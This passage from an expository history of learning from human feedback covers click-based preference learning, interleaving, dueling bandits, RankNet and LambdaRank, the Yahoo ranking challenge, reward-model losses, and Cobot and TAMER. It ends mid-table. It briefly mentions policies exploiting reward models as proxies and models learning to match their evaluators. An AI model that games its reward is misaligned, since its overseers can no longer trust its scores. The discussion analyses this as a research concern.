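Google had its own reason not to let user behaviour decide its launches. Nayak testified that live experiments were useful but could be "extremely misleading", especially about page quality. His example was clickbait, pages whose tempting headlines attract clicks even though the content is poor. If Google moves such pages down, some users still look for them, and the change looks like a failure in the live experiment. Google had noticed that, for small changes, page quality was "a little anticorrelated with clicks".

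Clicks have other weaknesses. Older pages have had more time to collect them, and rare queries get too few for the errors to average out. Users also can't click on a page they never see, whereas a rater can judge the twelfth result as easily as the second. A commenter on Tunkelang's 2008 post pointed out that clicks might show whether to swap the second and third results, but not whether the twelfth belongs in second place, because few people look that far down.

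Nayak had a motive to emphasise the limits of clicks, because he was a witness for Google and the two sides disagreed about how much Google's quality depended on its huge store of user data. But Norvig had given a similar account in 2008, long before the trial, so Google did not invent the argument for the court. Oard presented the other side, citing internal documents that he took to show that user data was key to launch decisions. The two accounts are compatible, since Google could use raters for its main measure and still reject a change that did badly in a live experiment.

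The clickbait argument assumes that the raters are right and the users' clicks are wrong. A sceptic could reply that people click on what they want and that Google's guidelines override those preferences. More ratings would not resolve this disagreement, because raters follow the guidelines, and neither would more clicks.

To check the IS score against outside evidence, Google staff ran experiments that changed the score and measured whether people searched more or less. Within the range they tested, usage rose and fell roughly in line with IS, and Nayak found it remarkable that people responded to changes they could hardly have noticed. The public transcript does not give the size of the effect, and the data scientists warned that the pattern might not hold for larger changes.

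This is good evidence that IS as a whole measures something users value. It is weaker evidence about clickbait, because IS combines relevance with reliability, and people may have searched more because the results were more relevant. The Bing bug also showed that more searching can mean worse results, so the finding is most convincing if people were coming back more often and not just repeating failed searches.

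## Reading clicks as preferences, 2002 to 2015

A click is a poor absolute rating because people click on the most promising result they see, even if the whole list is bad. In 1996, researchers tried three ranking methods on LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon's computer science pages. People who judged the results directly found large differences in quality between the methods, but the average position of the links users clicked was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3.

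Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, used these figures to argue that clicks should count as comparisons instead. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, gives the example of someone who searched for "support vector machine", got ten results and clicked on the first, third and seventh. If people read from the top, this person saw the second result before clicking on the third and chose to skip it. The clicks therefore imply five preferences:

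- result 3 over result 2
- result 7 over results 2, 4, 5 and 6

The click on the first result adds nothing, because there was no result above it to skip. The clicks also don't show which of the three clicked results was best, or whether the person looked at the last three results. If someone clicks only on the third result, that shows only that it looked better than the first two, and all three could still be useless.

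### The ranking support vector machine

Joachims then trained a scoring function on these pairs. A page's score was a weighted sum of features that described how well it matched the query, an approach he credited to Fuhr. To find the weights, he adapted the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, to rank pages.

The ranking support vector machine tries to put the winner of each pair at least one point ahead of the loser. If the winner is only 0.4 ahead, the pair has a shortfall of 0.6, and if it is 3 behind, the shortfall is 4. Training minimises

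½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (sum of the shortfalls)

The first term keeps the weights small. Without it, the program could turn a tiny lead into a full point by scaling up all the weights. The designer chooses C, which sets how much the shortfalls matter.

The support vector machine penalizes a badly misordered pair about as much as a Bradley–Terry reward model does, so a careless click does limited damage. The main difference is that the support vector machine stops penalizing a pair once the winner scores a full point higher, while Bradley–Terry training keeps pushing the scores apart.

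Unlike raters' comparisons, the pairs taken from clicks always place a result above one that had originally ranked higher, so a function that reversed the old rankings would satisfy all of them. Joachims therefore added 50 artificial pairs for each clicked result, which placed it above other candidates chosen at random. He wrote that these helped keep the new ranking fairly close to the original ones. The penalty in RLHF for straying from the starting model has a similar purpose, although nothing suggests that one idea led to the other.

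To test the method, Joachims built Striver, which sent each query to Google and four other search engines and reordered the links they returned. About 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund began using it on 31 October 2001. Within three weeks, they had clicked on at least one result for 260 queries. Joachims trained the scoring function on this data and compared it with Google on 88 new queries, using a merged list of both rankings. The group clicked on more of the trained function's links for 29 queries and more of Google's for 13, a statistically significant difference. The other 46 queries were ties or had no clicks.

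Striver's win over Google was small, and the comparison was not quite fair because Striver could use Google's own ranking. One of the largest weights in Striver's ranking function, 0.48, went to pages in Google's top ten. The function also reflected the preferences of one research group, with a weight of 0.22 for pages from CiteSeer, a database of scientific papers. Joachims took this as an argument for adapting search engines to small groups of users. The experiment gives little reason to think the same weights would have suited anyone else.

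### What searchers look at

Reading clicks as preferences assumes that people look at the results they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked this using usable eye-tracking recordings from 29 students who answered ten questions with Google. Before clicking on the third result, the students had looked at the second 83 per cent of the time and at the first 74 per cent. They looked at the result just below their click only about half the time, so not clicking on that result is much weaker evidence of preference.

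In a second experiment, the researchers altered Google's results without the students suspecting it. Some students got the normal list, some got it with the first two results swapped, and others got it in reverse order. Separate judges saw the result summaries in random order and ranked them by how promising they looked.

The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more, only partly because it was usually better. Among students with the normal list who clicked on just one of the top two, 19 out of 20 chose the first when the judges preferred it, and 5 out of 7 chose it even when the judges preferred the second. These numbers are small, but the bias persisted after the swap, when 10 out of 17 chose the first result although the judges preferred the second. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, because the students seemed to trust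 Google to put the best result at the top.

Clicks also showed a quality bias. Students with reversed lists clicked on results that the judges ranked lower, at 3.27 on average instead of 2.67. A click is therefore weaker evidence of relevance when the page of results is worse overall.

Comparisons between a clicked result and the higher-ranked results a user skipped remained fairly accurate despite both biases. They matched the judges' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time in the first experiment, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. Swapping or reversing the results made no significant difference. This makes sense because the user passed over a higher result to click a lower one, which trust in Google cannot explain.

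Other ways of reading clicks did worse. In the second experiment, the rule that a later click is on a better result than an earlier one matched the judges only 47 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A rule can also look more accurate than it is if it tends to favour results that Google ranked higher. Preferring each clicked result to the unclicked one just below it would be right 62 per cent of the time even if everybody clicked on the first link without considering the others.

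The students chose between summaries of pages rather than the pages themselves. When judges assessed the pages, they agreed with the preferences inferred from clicks 78 per cent of the time, and with each other 86 per cent of the time. A misleading summary can therefore draw clicks to the worse page, but this happened too rarely to make the data useless.

Joachims, Radlinski and colleagues (2007) extended the method to searches in which people reword a query, and found that preferences inferred between results from different queries were also accurate. Google helped to fund this work, and Laura Granka, one of the researchers, had joined the company by the time it was published, so Google had at least one way to learn how to interpret clicks. Users' reactions to chatbots have similar biases. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) tries to correct for selection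 bias in these reactions, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results from training on user feedback.

### Interleaving two rankings

Preferences between pages can train a ranking function, but a search company also needs to know which of two functions is better. Interleaving answers that by merging their results into one list and counting the clicks on each function's contributions. Joachims used an early form of it to compare Striver with Google. A later form, team-draft interleaving, resembles two captains picking teams:

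1. Both functions rank the pages for a user's query.
2. The software tosses a coin to decide which ranking goes first. It takes the top result from that ranking, then the highest result from the other ranking that is not already on the list.
3. It repeats the toss and the two picks until the list is full.
4. The user sees an ordinary page of results, with no sign of where each came from.
5. Each click counts for the ranking that supplied the result, and the ranking with more clicks wins the query.

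Suppose ranking A starts with pages P, Q, R and S, and ranking B with Q, T, P and U. B wins the first toss, so B adds Q to the list and then A adds P. A wins the second toss and adds R, its highest page not yet on the list, and B then adds T. The user sees Q, P, R, T and clicks on P and R, which both came from A, so A wins by two clicks to none. A single query is weak evidence, but the better ranking should win more often over thousands of queries.

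The coin tosses give both rankings an equal chance of the top position, so trust bias favours neither. Interleaving also has the same person judge both rankings on the same query. This removes a large source of noise in live experiments that compare two groups of users, where one group may happen to click more or ask harder questions.

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested interleaving on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. They made its results worse to different degrees, for example by shuffling the top results, so they knew which version was better. They also tried eight absolute measures of behaviour, including the number of clicks, how often people reworded a query and how often they gave up without clicking. None of the eight reliably reflected the known differences with the amount of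 data they had, but two forms of interleaving did.

"How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?" (2008) describes its experiment designs as adapted from sensory analysis, the field that studies how people perceive products through taste, smell and the other senses. This is a documented link between taste testing and web search.

Because the arXiv versions differed a great deal, the experiment did not show whether interleaving could detect the small improvements that search companies usually test. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) used data from Bing to examine this and found that, for very small differences, interleaving 50,000 searches was about as reliable as having raters judge the results of 5,000 queries. For a large company, the searches are far cheaper than the raters' judgments because its users make them anyway.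 In 2012 Olivier Chapelle, Joachims, Radlinski and Yisong Yue combined data from two commercial search engines and arXiv in a larger validation of the method.

In *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*, Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski (2015) called A/B tests the gold standard but noted that they can need millions of queries to detect a difference. Across 38 large experiments, interleaving was ten to a hundred times as sensitive, but it did not always pick the same winner. The researchers improved its agreement with the A/B tests by changing how much credit each click earned.

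Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because interleaving shows both rankings on the same page and so can't test a new page layout or a faster server. It also rewards clickbait, which was one of Google's reasons for trusting raters over clicks. The method is still useful for comparing rankings. Wikipedia's search software includes an implementation, and the code comments, reproduced in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, credit the 2008 paper.

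### A search engine that trains itself

Interleaving was an evaluation tool until *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) proposed using its results for training. An ordinary bandit algorithm receives a score for each option it tries, while a dueling bandit algorithm receives only the winner of each comparison between two options.

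Their algorithm starts with a list of weights, w, for the search engine's scoring function. For each query, it creates a challenger, w′, by changing the weights in a random direction. It then interleaves the two rankings and uses the clicks to decide which wins. If the challenger wins, the algorithm moves w a small step in the challenger's direction. Otherwise, w stays the same. Many of these steps are mistakes, since a worse challenger sometimes wins by luck, but better challengers win more often, so the weights improve on average.

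The engine is serving real people while it learns, so bad experiments have a cost. Yue and Joachims measured this cost as regret, which adds up the following quantity over all queries:

[P(best beats w) − ½] + [P(best beats w′) − ½]

Here "best" refers to the best possible set of weights, which the algorithm isn't given. If 60 per cent of users would prefer the best ranking to the current one and 70 per cent would prefer it to the challenger, the query adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret. A query adds no regret once both rankings are as good as the best.

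Yue and Joachims proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected regret after T queries grows no faster than T^(3/4). If the number of queries grows sixteenfold, the limit on total regret grows eightfold, so the limit on average regret per query halves. They assumed, among other things, that each set of weights has a fixed value and that the chance of one set beating another depends on the difference between their values. In their experiments, they used the logistic function to convert this difference into a probability, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula applied to whole ranking functions.

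They tested the algorithm only on simulated users. Their most realistic test used Microsoft search data in which people had graded about 50 documents for each query. A simulated user was more likely to prefer the ranking that scored higher on these grades, and a lead of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave a ranking a 62 per cent chance of winning. After ten million comparisons, the algorithm's rankings scored about 0.596, close to the 0.612 of a ranking support vector machine that had direct access to preferences between documents. The algorithm could also wait for 100 comparisons before each update with no loss of quality, which would suit a company that might prefer to update its search engine once a day.

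The simulated users all wanted the same thing, unlike real users. Yue and Joachims relaxed a related assumption in *Beat the Mean Bandit* (2011), which chooses among a fixed set of rankings instead of adjusting weights. Earlier theory assumed that if 60 per cent of users prefer A to B and 55 per cent prefer B to C, at least 60 per cent prefer A to C. Their algorithm tolerated some violations of this rule, and they drew on preferences measured by interleaving six real ranking functions.

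*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) removed the need for the system to produce two outputs for comparison. The system offers one output, and the user's reaction supplies a slightly better one. A searcher might click on a lower result, or someone reading a machine translation might correct a phrase. The correction shows that the new translation is better than the old one, but not that it is the best possible.

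### Dueling bandits and RLHF

A dueling bandit and RLHF both improve a system by comparing its own outputs, and both can keep collecting comparisons as the system changes. The 2009 dueling bandit has no reward model. It uses each comparison for one small step and then discards it, which helps explain why it needed millions of them. A reward model needs fewer comparisons because it reuses what it learned from raters, but it is a proxy that the policy can exploit. A dueling bandit has no fixed model to exploit because it gets a new human reaction at every step, though it can still learn to attract clicks with misleading results.

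The ranking support vector machine is closer to a reward model because it learns a scoring function from comparisons and applies it to new queries. It also belongs to learning to rank, the field OpenAI credited for its reward modelling in 2020.

The clearest links between dueling-bandit theory and language models date from 2024, when RLHF was already well established, so they show researchers using the theory to improve RLHF, not to invent it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes preference training as a contextual dueling bandit, citing Yue and colleagues (2012). The context is the user's question, the two options are the model's answers, and the rater's choice determines which one wins.

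This description is useful mainly for deciding which answers to compare. If a reward model already predicts with high confidence that one answer will beat another, paying a rater to compare them wastes money. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) suggests having a language model write many answers and using a bandit algorithm to pick the two that a person will see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), which cites Yue's early work, reports matching direct preference optimisation with about half as many preference labels. According to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), ActiveDPO also selects comparisons using uncertainty measures inspired by dueling bandits.

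The theoretical evidence for such methods is stronger than the evidence from use with real people. The experiments in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, for instance, generated every preference at random, with probabilities based on the difference between two scores, so the simulated preferences did not include the effects of fatigue, bias or a tendency to favour the first answer.

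## Training search rankers on raters' scores, 2005 onwards

Besides clicks, search companies could train ranking functions on the large stocks of raters' scores they had gathered to compare versions of their engines. In 2004 Microsoft's researchers and its web search team began a joint project to improve the company's search results, and over the next several years they launched three generations of ranking algorithms. The first, RankNet, learned by minimising the same formula that OpenAI used for its reward model in 2020.

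### RankNet and the reward model's loss

Microsoft's existing ranker could only add up weighted features, and training it took several days on a cluster of computers. In a retrospective on Microsoft Research's RankNet project, Chris Burges recalls that training RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, describe RankNet as a neural network that turns a list of numbers about a query and a page into one score.

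Raters had graded pages from 1, for a poor match, to 5, for an excellent one. Burges and his colleagues reasoned that a search engine has to order pages correctly but does not have to predict their grades, so they turned the grades into comparisons between pairs of pages. If a query has four pages with grades of 5, 3, 3 and 1, five of the six pairs have a better page and a worse one, and the sixth is a tie. The researchers left ties out of their main experiment after finding on artificial data that including them made little difference.

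The network scores the two pages of a pair separately, and the logistic function converts the difference into P, the predicted chance that the first page is better. Training minimises

loss = −T × ln P − (1 − T) × ln(1 − P)

where T is the target, or the chance that the network ought to predict. If the raters graded the first page higher, T is 1 and the second term disappears, which leaves

loss = −ln P = ln(1 + e^−(better page's score − worse page's score))

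If the network scores the better page 2.0 and the worse one 1.0, the gap of 1 gives P = 0.731 and a loss of −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If the network reversed the scores, P would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Equal scores still give a loss of 0.693, so training pushes them apart.

For their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues minimised the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen summary) − r(x, other summary))

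Here x is the post to be summarised, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. A labeller's choice of one summary is equivalent to a target of 1, which makes the two losses identical. If the chosen summary scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the loss is again 0.313.

RankNet's version is slightly more general. If three out of four judges prefer one page, the designer can set T to 0.75, and the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, adds that judges could compare pages directly instead of grading them, and that the method would still work even if a confused judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

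Burges and his colleagues took RankNet's logistic function from earlier work on neural networks. They cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and explained how its model was related to theirs, but thought it too restrictive to assume that every item has an underlying worth. Stiennon and colleagues cited neither RankNet nor Bradley and Terry. Their citations for learning to rank were a 2011 book on the field and work by Fuhr and Joachims.

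RankNet differs from a reward model much more in its inputs than in its loss. Like Fuhr's function, it relied on inputs that engineers had chosen, in this case 569 numbers such as counts of the query's words in a page's title.

### Learning from scores meant for evaluation

The RankNet data came from a commercial search engine and covered 17,004 queries, each with up to 1,000 pages. The researchers used two-thirds of the queries for training and the rest for validation and testing.

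Raters had originally graded these pages to evaluate the top results, so they had seen mostly decent pages, and some that they called poor were still quite relevant. A network trained only on these grades would have few examples of irrelevant pages. Tesauro had met the same difficulty in backgammon. To address it, Burges and colleagues added randomly chosen ungraded pages as examples of low relevance, which gave them 384,314 pages and 3,464,289 pairs.

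The rankers were evaluated with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure of ranking quality. A page with grade g earns 2^g − 1 points, so a 5 earns 31 and a 3 earns 7. NDCG divides each page's points by the logarithm of one plus its position, adds up the values for the first 15 results, and divides the total by the highest possible total for that query, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

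| Method | NDCG on test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 minutes |
| PRank, large margin | 0.454 | 10 hours 23 minutes |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 minutes |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 hours 51 minutes |

The one-layer and two-layer versions of RankNet both beat RankProp and the PRank methods, which learned from one page at a time. The difference between the two RankNet versions was not statistically significant. All the scores look low partly because raters had graded only about 1 per cent of the test pages. Ungraded pages counted as zero, so a ranker's score fell whenever it moved a good but ungraded page up the results.

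### LambdaRank and LambdaMART

RankNet treats all misordered pairs alike, although searchers mostly look at the top of the page. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) shows how this can favor a worse ranking. Suppose a query returns ten results, of which only the first and tenth are relevant. Eight pairs are in the wrong order, because eight irrelevant pages rank above the tenth. Moving the relevant pages to second and third place leaves only two wrong pairs. By RankNet's standard this is a big improvement, but the searcher now sees an irrelevant page first.

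Training on NDCG directly would avoid this, but it is difficult because a small change in the scores usually leaves the pages in the same order and NDCG unchanged. When two pages do swap places, NDCG jumps. It therefore can't be used to guide the small corrections through which a network learns.

The three researchers noticed that training needs only a direction and a strength for the push on each page's score, not the measure itself. Their method, LambdaRank, takes the push that RankNet would give a pair of pages and multiplies it by how much NDCG would change if the two swapped places. If a page worth 15 points stands just below one worth 1 point, swapping them changes NDCG about 31 times as much in first and second place as in ninth and tenth. For the same gap in scores, LambdaRank therefore pushes about 31 times as hard at the top.

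The team tried ten rules and kept this one because it did best on web search data. LambdaRank then gave higher NDCG than RankNet on artificial data and in a web search test with 10,000 queries. On a company's internal search, with only 400 queries in all, the difference was not significant. LambdaRank also trained faster, because the program could add up all the pushes on a page before adjusting the network instead of running the network again for every pair. The same change made RankNet train five to eight times as fast.

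LambdaRank was not mathematically guaranteed to maximise NDCG, so Burges and others tested whether it did by moving a trained model's weights slightly in random directions. If 459 such moves all lower NDCG, one can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of directions would raise it.

LambdaMART, the next version, applies the same pushes to decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a page's features and returns a number, and each new tree corrects the total of the earlier ones. Bing was using ensembles of such trees when Burges wrote his retrospective, about ten years after the RankNet paper. The default ranking method in XGBoost, a popular open-source library for tree models, is derived from LambdaMART.

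Microsoft was using NDCG to evaluate its rankers at the time, so with LambdaRank it used NDCG's formula in training as well as the raters' scores. Training now matched evaluation in emphasizing the results people see, as a ranker should. But this also made a higher NDCG weaker evidence that searchers were better off. If the formula gave the first position too much weight, for example, the ranker would learn that mistake and score well because of it.

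### The Yahoo challenge

By 2010 several search companies were training on raters' grades. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes a public contest in which Yahoo released part of the data it used to train its own ranking functions. Professional editors had graded 883,000 pages for 36,000 queries as perfect, excellent, good, fair or bad. Yahoo chose the pages by pooling, as TREC did, taking the top five from several systems and from rival search engines. It withheld the queries and page addresses because a competitor could have trained a search engine on them.

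The organisers judged entries by expected reciprocal rank, which is based on a model of a person who reads down the list until a page satisfies them. A perfect page satisfies this person 94 per cent of the time, an excellent one 44 per cent, a good one 19 per cent, a fair one 6 per cent and a bad one never. The score is the average of one divided by the position where the person stops, so stopping at the second result counts as a half.

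The contest allowed each team only one submission every eight hours, partly to stop teams from working out the hidden grades. The final ranking used a separate set of queries, and results on those stayed secret until the end. Some people created up to 200 accounts to get round the submission limit, and the organisers tried to remove the extra accounts. That left 1,055 registered teams, of which 383 submitted at least one entry.

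Burges's team from Microsoft won the main track with a combination of twelve models, eight of them LambdaMART. Its lead over second place was too small to be statistically significant. Yahoo's own baselines made a more interesting comparison:

| Method | Score on the final test |
|---|---|
| A single measure of how well the text matches | 0.429 |
| Linear ranking support vector machine, trained on pairs | 0.437 |
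| Decision trees, trained by regression to predict grades | 0.462 |
| Winning combination | 0.469 |

The regression trees predicted each page's grade on its own, as Fuhr's function had in 1989, rather than learning from pairs, and they still came close to the winner. Chapelle and Chang had expected the more advanced ranking methods to do much better. They suggested that some published improvements were flukes on small datasets, and that most papers had tested linear functions, which are too simple to fit the grades well. The choice of loss, which determines the errors that training penalises most, matters less for a flexible function than for a linear one because the flexible function makes fewer errors of any kind.

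### Google's hand-built ranking

Google was slower to adopt machine learning for ranking. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google's search team used little of it from 2004 to 2014. The team held what he called a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers should understand in detail how the system worked, so they could find the cause when it failed. They designed the ranking functions by hand and sometimes let a program learn a few of the parameters. Google almost certainly knew about the alternative, because Tal Shaked, who had worked on RankNet, had joined the company by the time the RankNet paper came out.

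Raters' judgements could shape Google's hand-crafted signals as well as its neural networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case, records Kim as saying that almost all of Google's signals, the measures that feed into its ranking, are still hand-crafted. According to Kim, Google produces most of these signals by using regression to fit a curve to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels, and the hand-crafting consists largely of choosing the curve and its thresholds.

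Kim thought this gave Google an advantage over Microsoft, whose complex learned systems he considered hard to repair. He was describing a competitor from the outside, and his employer was then in a lawsuit about how good its search engine was and why. His concern is still reasonable, because when a network with millions of parameters ranks a page badly, an engineer can't simply look up the rule responsible.

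Google's policy changed in 2015 with RankBrain, a neural network that used the text of a query and a document to score how relevant the document was. Nayak called it the biggest improvement to search that he could remember. The next improvement of that size was DeepRank, which used BERT, a language model from Google's researchers. His example was the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google had been returning a page about filling prescriptions in general, but with DeepRank it returned one about whether a friend or relative could collect them.

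### Teaching to the test

Google trained these networks on the same kind of ratings it used to measure search quality, which is what Oard meant by "teaching to the test". He listed six components, with descriptions adapted from a slide by Google's expert witness. Google fine-tuned RankBrain and DeepRank on information satisfaction (IS) ratings after other training. For two smaller components, it used ratings to learn how their output should affect the ranking. It trained RankEmbed BERT, which finds documents close in meaning to the query, on click logs and ratings.

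Navboost counts how often people click on each page for each query. Google chose some of its parameters to maximise the IS ratings of the resulting rankings, so raters' judgements helped to decide how much users' clicks should count. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) explains that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better experience.

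Google's public statement that raters do not directly affect rankings is accurate if it refers to individual ratings. When someone searches for a carrot cake recipe, Google does not look up what a rater thought of each page. But the ratings were used for training as well as evaluation. If raters consistently mark down recipes that come after a long personal story, a network trained on their ratings could learn to rank all such pages lower, including thousands that no rater has opened.

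Developers usually keep some queries out of the training data to detect rankers that have merely memorised particular ratings. These queries do not reveal whether a ranker has learned habits that raters share, because the same people, or others following the same guidelines, grade both sets. For example, a network could learn raters' tendency to undervalue recent pages, and its IS score would rise as a result.

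Oard's public slides give no figure for how much the training raised Google's score, and he had been hired to dispute Google's case. His argument is stronger when applied to the comparison with Bing than as a criticism of the training itself. A ranker that learns from ratings will mostly get better if the ratings mostly reflect what searchers want, and Google's finding that usage rose with IS suggests that they do.

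Other data can correct for what raters miss. Google's Instant Glue system collects users' clicks and other reactions from the past 24 hours, with a delay of about ten minutes. After the attack in Nice, these reactions showed that people searching for "nice pictures" no longer wanted the usual block of images.

Publishers can also write new pages that exploit a search ranker's mistakes, so the ranker, like the scoring function in the last step of RLHF, has to score text that has been optimised to score well. Kim recalled content farms, companies that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Google's ranking at the time was based partly on the links pointing to a page, and the farms built large sites to collect visitors and show them advertisements. Google responded in about 2008 by setting up a team to work on page quality.

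### Ranking losses for language models

Like the Yahoo contestants, developers of reward models can either fit scores to comparisons with RankNet's loss or use regression to predict absolute ratings. Comparing the two methods fairly is difficult because most datasets contain only one kind of judgement. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected both kinds for the same answers.

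For each prompt, three to five people rated two answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness. They then had to say which answer was slightly better, better or much better, and could not call a tie. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still agreed on a preference 45.5 per cent of the time, so the comparisons contained information that the ratings did not.

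Agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair of answers, and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged out to no preference. The remaining 7,118 pairs were much less noisy than a typical set of comparisons.

They tried ordinary Bradley–Terry training and two versions that account for the strength of each preference. The margin version, which Meta had used for its Llama 2 models, subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the gap between the scores, so a much better answer has to be further ahead. The new scaled version multiplies the whole loss by 1, 2 or 3 instead. The table shows how each method treats a pair with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and how the resulting reward models did on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model picks the better of two answers.

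| Training method | Loss if slightly better | Loss if much better | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.313 | 0.313 | 91.5 |
| Margin | 0.693 | 2.127 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 0.313 | 0.940 | 92.7 |

The scaled loss works much like LambdaRank, which also multiplies RankNet's gradient for each pair by how much the pair matters. Wang and colleagues present the scaled loss as a variation on the margin loss rather than an idea from search. They also credit Bradley–Terry reward models to two papers from 2022, although OpenAI had used the Bradley–Terry loss in 2020 and Microsoft in 2005.

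Regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, about the same as the best result from comparisons. This matches the lesson of the Yahoo challenge, since a 70-billion-parameter language model is a very flexible function. Regression scores also have a fixed meaning, where 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful at all. One of the Bradley–Terry models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which could be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

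The two methods worked best together. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons, with the scaled loss, scored 93.7. A further adjustment to its weights raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard in October 2024. These scores measure how often a reward model picks the right answer, which is not quite the same as how well it trains a policy. Wang and colleagues also used their best model to train a policy, which did much better than the model it started from on tests judged by GPT-4.

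RewardBench also had a teaching-to-the-test problem. In its hardest category of conversations, the Nvidia model trailed a rival, Skywork, by 5.7 points. The two were never more than 2.2 points apart where people had decided which answer was better, but Skywork led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided. Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4, so it had probably learned to match them.

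## Human ratings as reward for game players, robots and translators, 2001 to 2018

Walker collected her callers' ratings before training ELVIS on them. Another group at the same laboratory, AT&T Labs, let people reward and punish a program while it ran. This approach needed no survey or fitted formula, but it depended on volunteers who could stop giving feedback whenever they liked.

### Cobot

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people chatted and performed simulated actions such as hugging. It was already popular because it could tell users who talked to whom. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) let it act without being asked. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, quoting the sports pages, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent.

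Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot applied the feedback to the last of these actions. It also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment, because people had been hugging and spanking it for months. Some feedback went to the wrong action. For example, if someone rewarded Cobot for answering a question well, it might credit the roll call it had started a minute earlier.

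The researchers expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and did not want them to decide how Cobot treated everyone, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. Over five months, 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of Cobot's 63,123 actions, or about one in twenty. Most of them, 218, gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One, whom the paper calls User M, gave it 594 times.

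For most users, Cobot had too little feedback to learn anything and kept choosing almost at random. It learned more from the few users with strong, consistent tastes. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them 99 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent by chance.

Reinforcement learning researchers normally measure success by a rise in average reward, but Cobot's fell, even from User M, whose wishes it had clearly learned. Isbell and colleagues explained that people tire of things that amused them at first, and that satisfied users see no need to keep saying so. Silence could therefore mean that a user was happy, bored or away from the keyboard. The researchers could show that Cobot's behaviour matched the feedback it had received, but they had no good measure of whether people liked Cobot more than before.

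### TAMER

Peter Stone, who had worked on Cobot, later developed TAMER with Bradley Knox. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, pointed out that Cobot had used people's reactions as the reward in a standard algorithm, without explicitly modelling how people gave them. TAMER learned to predict the reactions instead:

1. The program considers every action open to it and predicts how much the trainer would reward each one.
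2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. The trainer can press one key to approve or another to disapprove.
4. If the trainer presses a key, the program compares the feedback with its prediction and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Otherwise it changes nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or content.

The last rule deals with part of Cobot's problem, since a trainer's silence no longer counts as evidence.

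Unlike most reinforcement learning algorithms, TAMER also did not add up future rewards. In Tetris, a badly placed piece may do no harm until ten pieces later, and an ordinary algorithm has to work out which move caused the problem. A human trainer can see at once that the piece has left an awkward gap. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that the trainer's feedback on a move already took its consequences into account, which reduced the task to ordinary prediction.

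Timing is harder in faster tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the program chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can react. TAMER treated a key press as a response to something that had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and gave each action credit in proportion to how much of that window it filled. For example, an action that lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the key press filled a quarter of the window, so it got 25 per cent of the credit. The two actions before it got 37.5 per cent each.

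Nine people trained Tetris players, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Knox and Stone told them that practice would take about 10 minutes and the real session about 15. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for methods that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
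|---|---|---|---|
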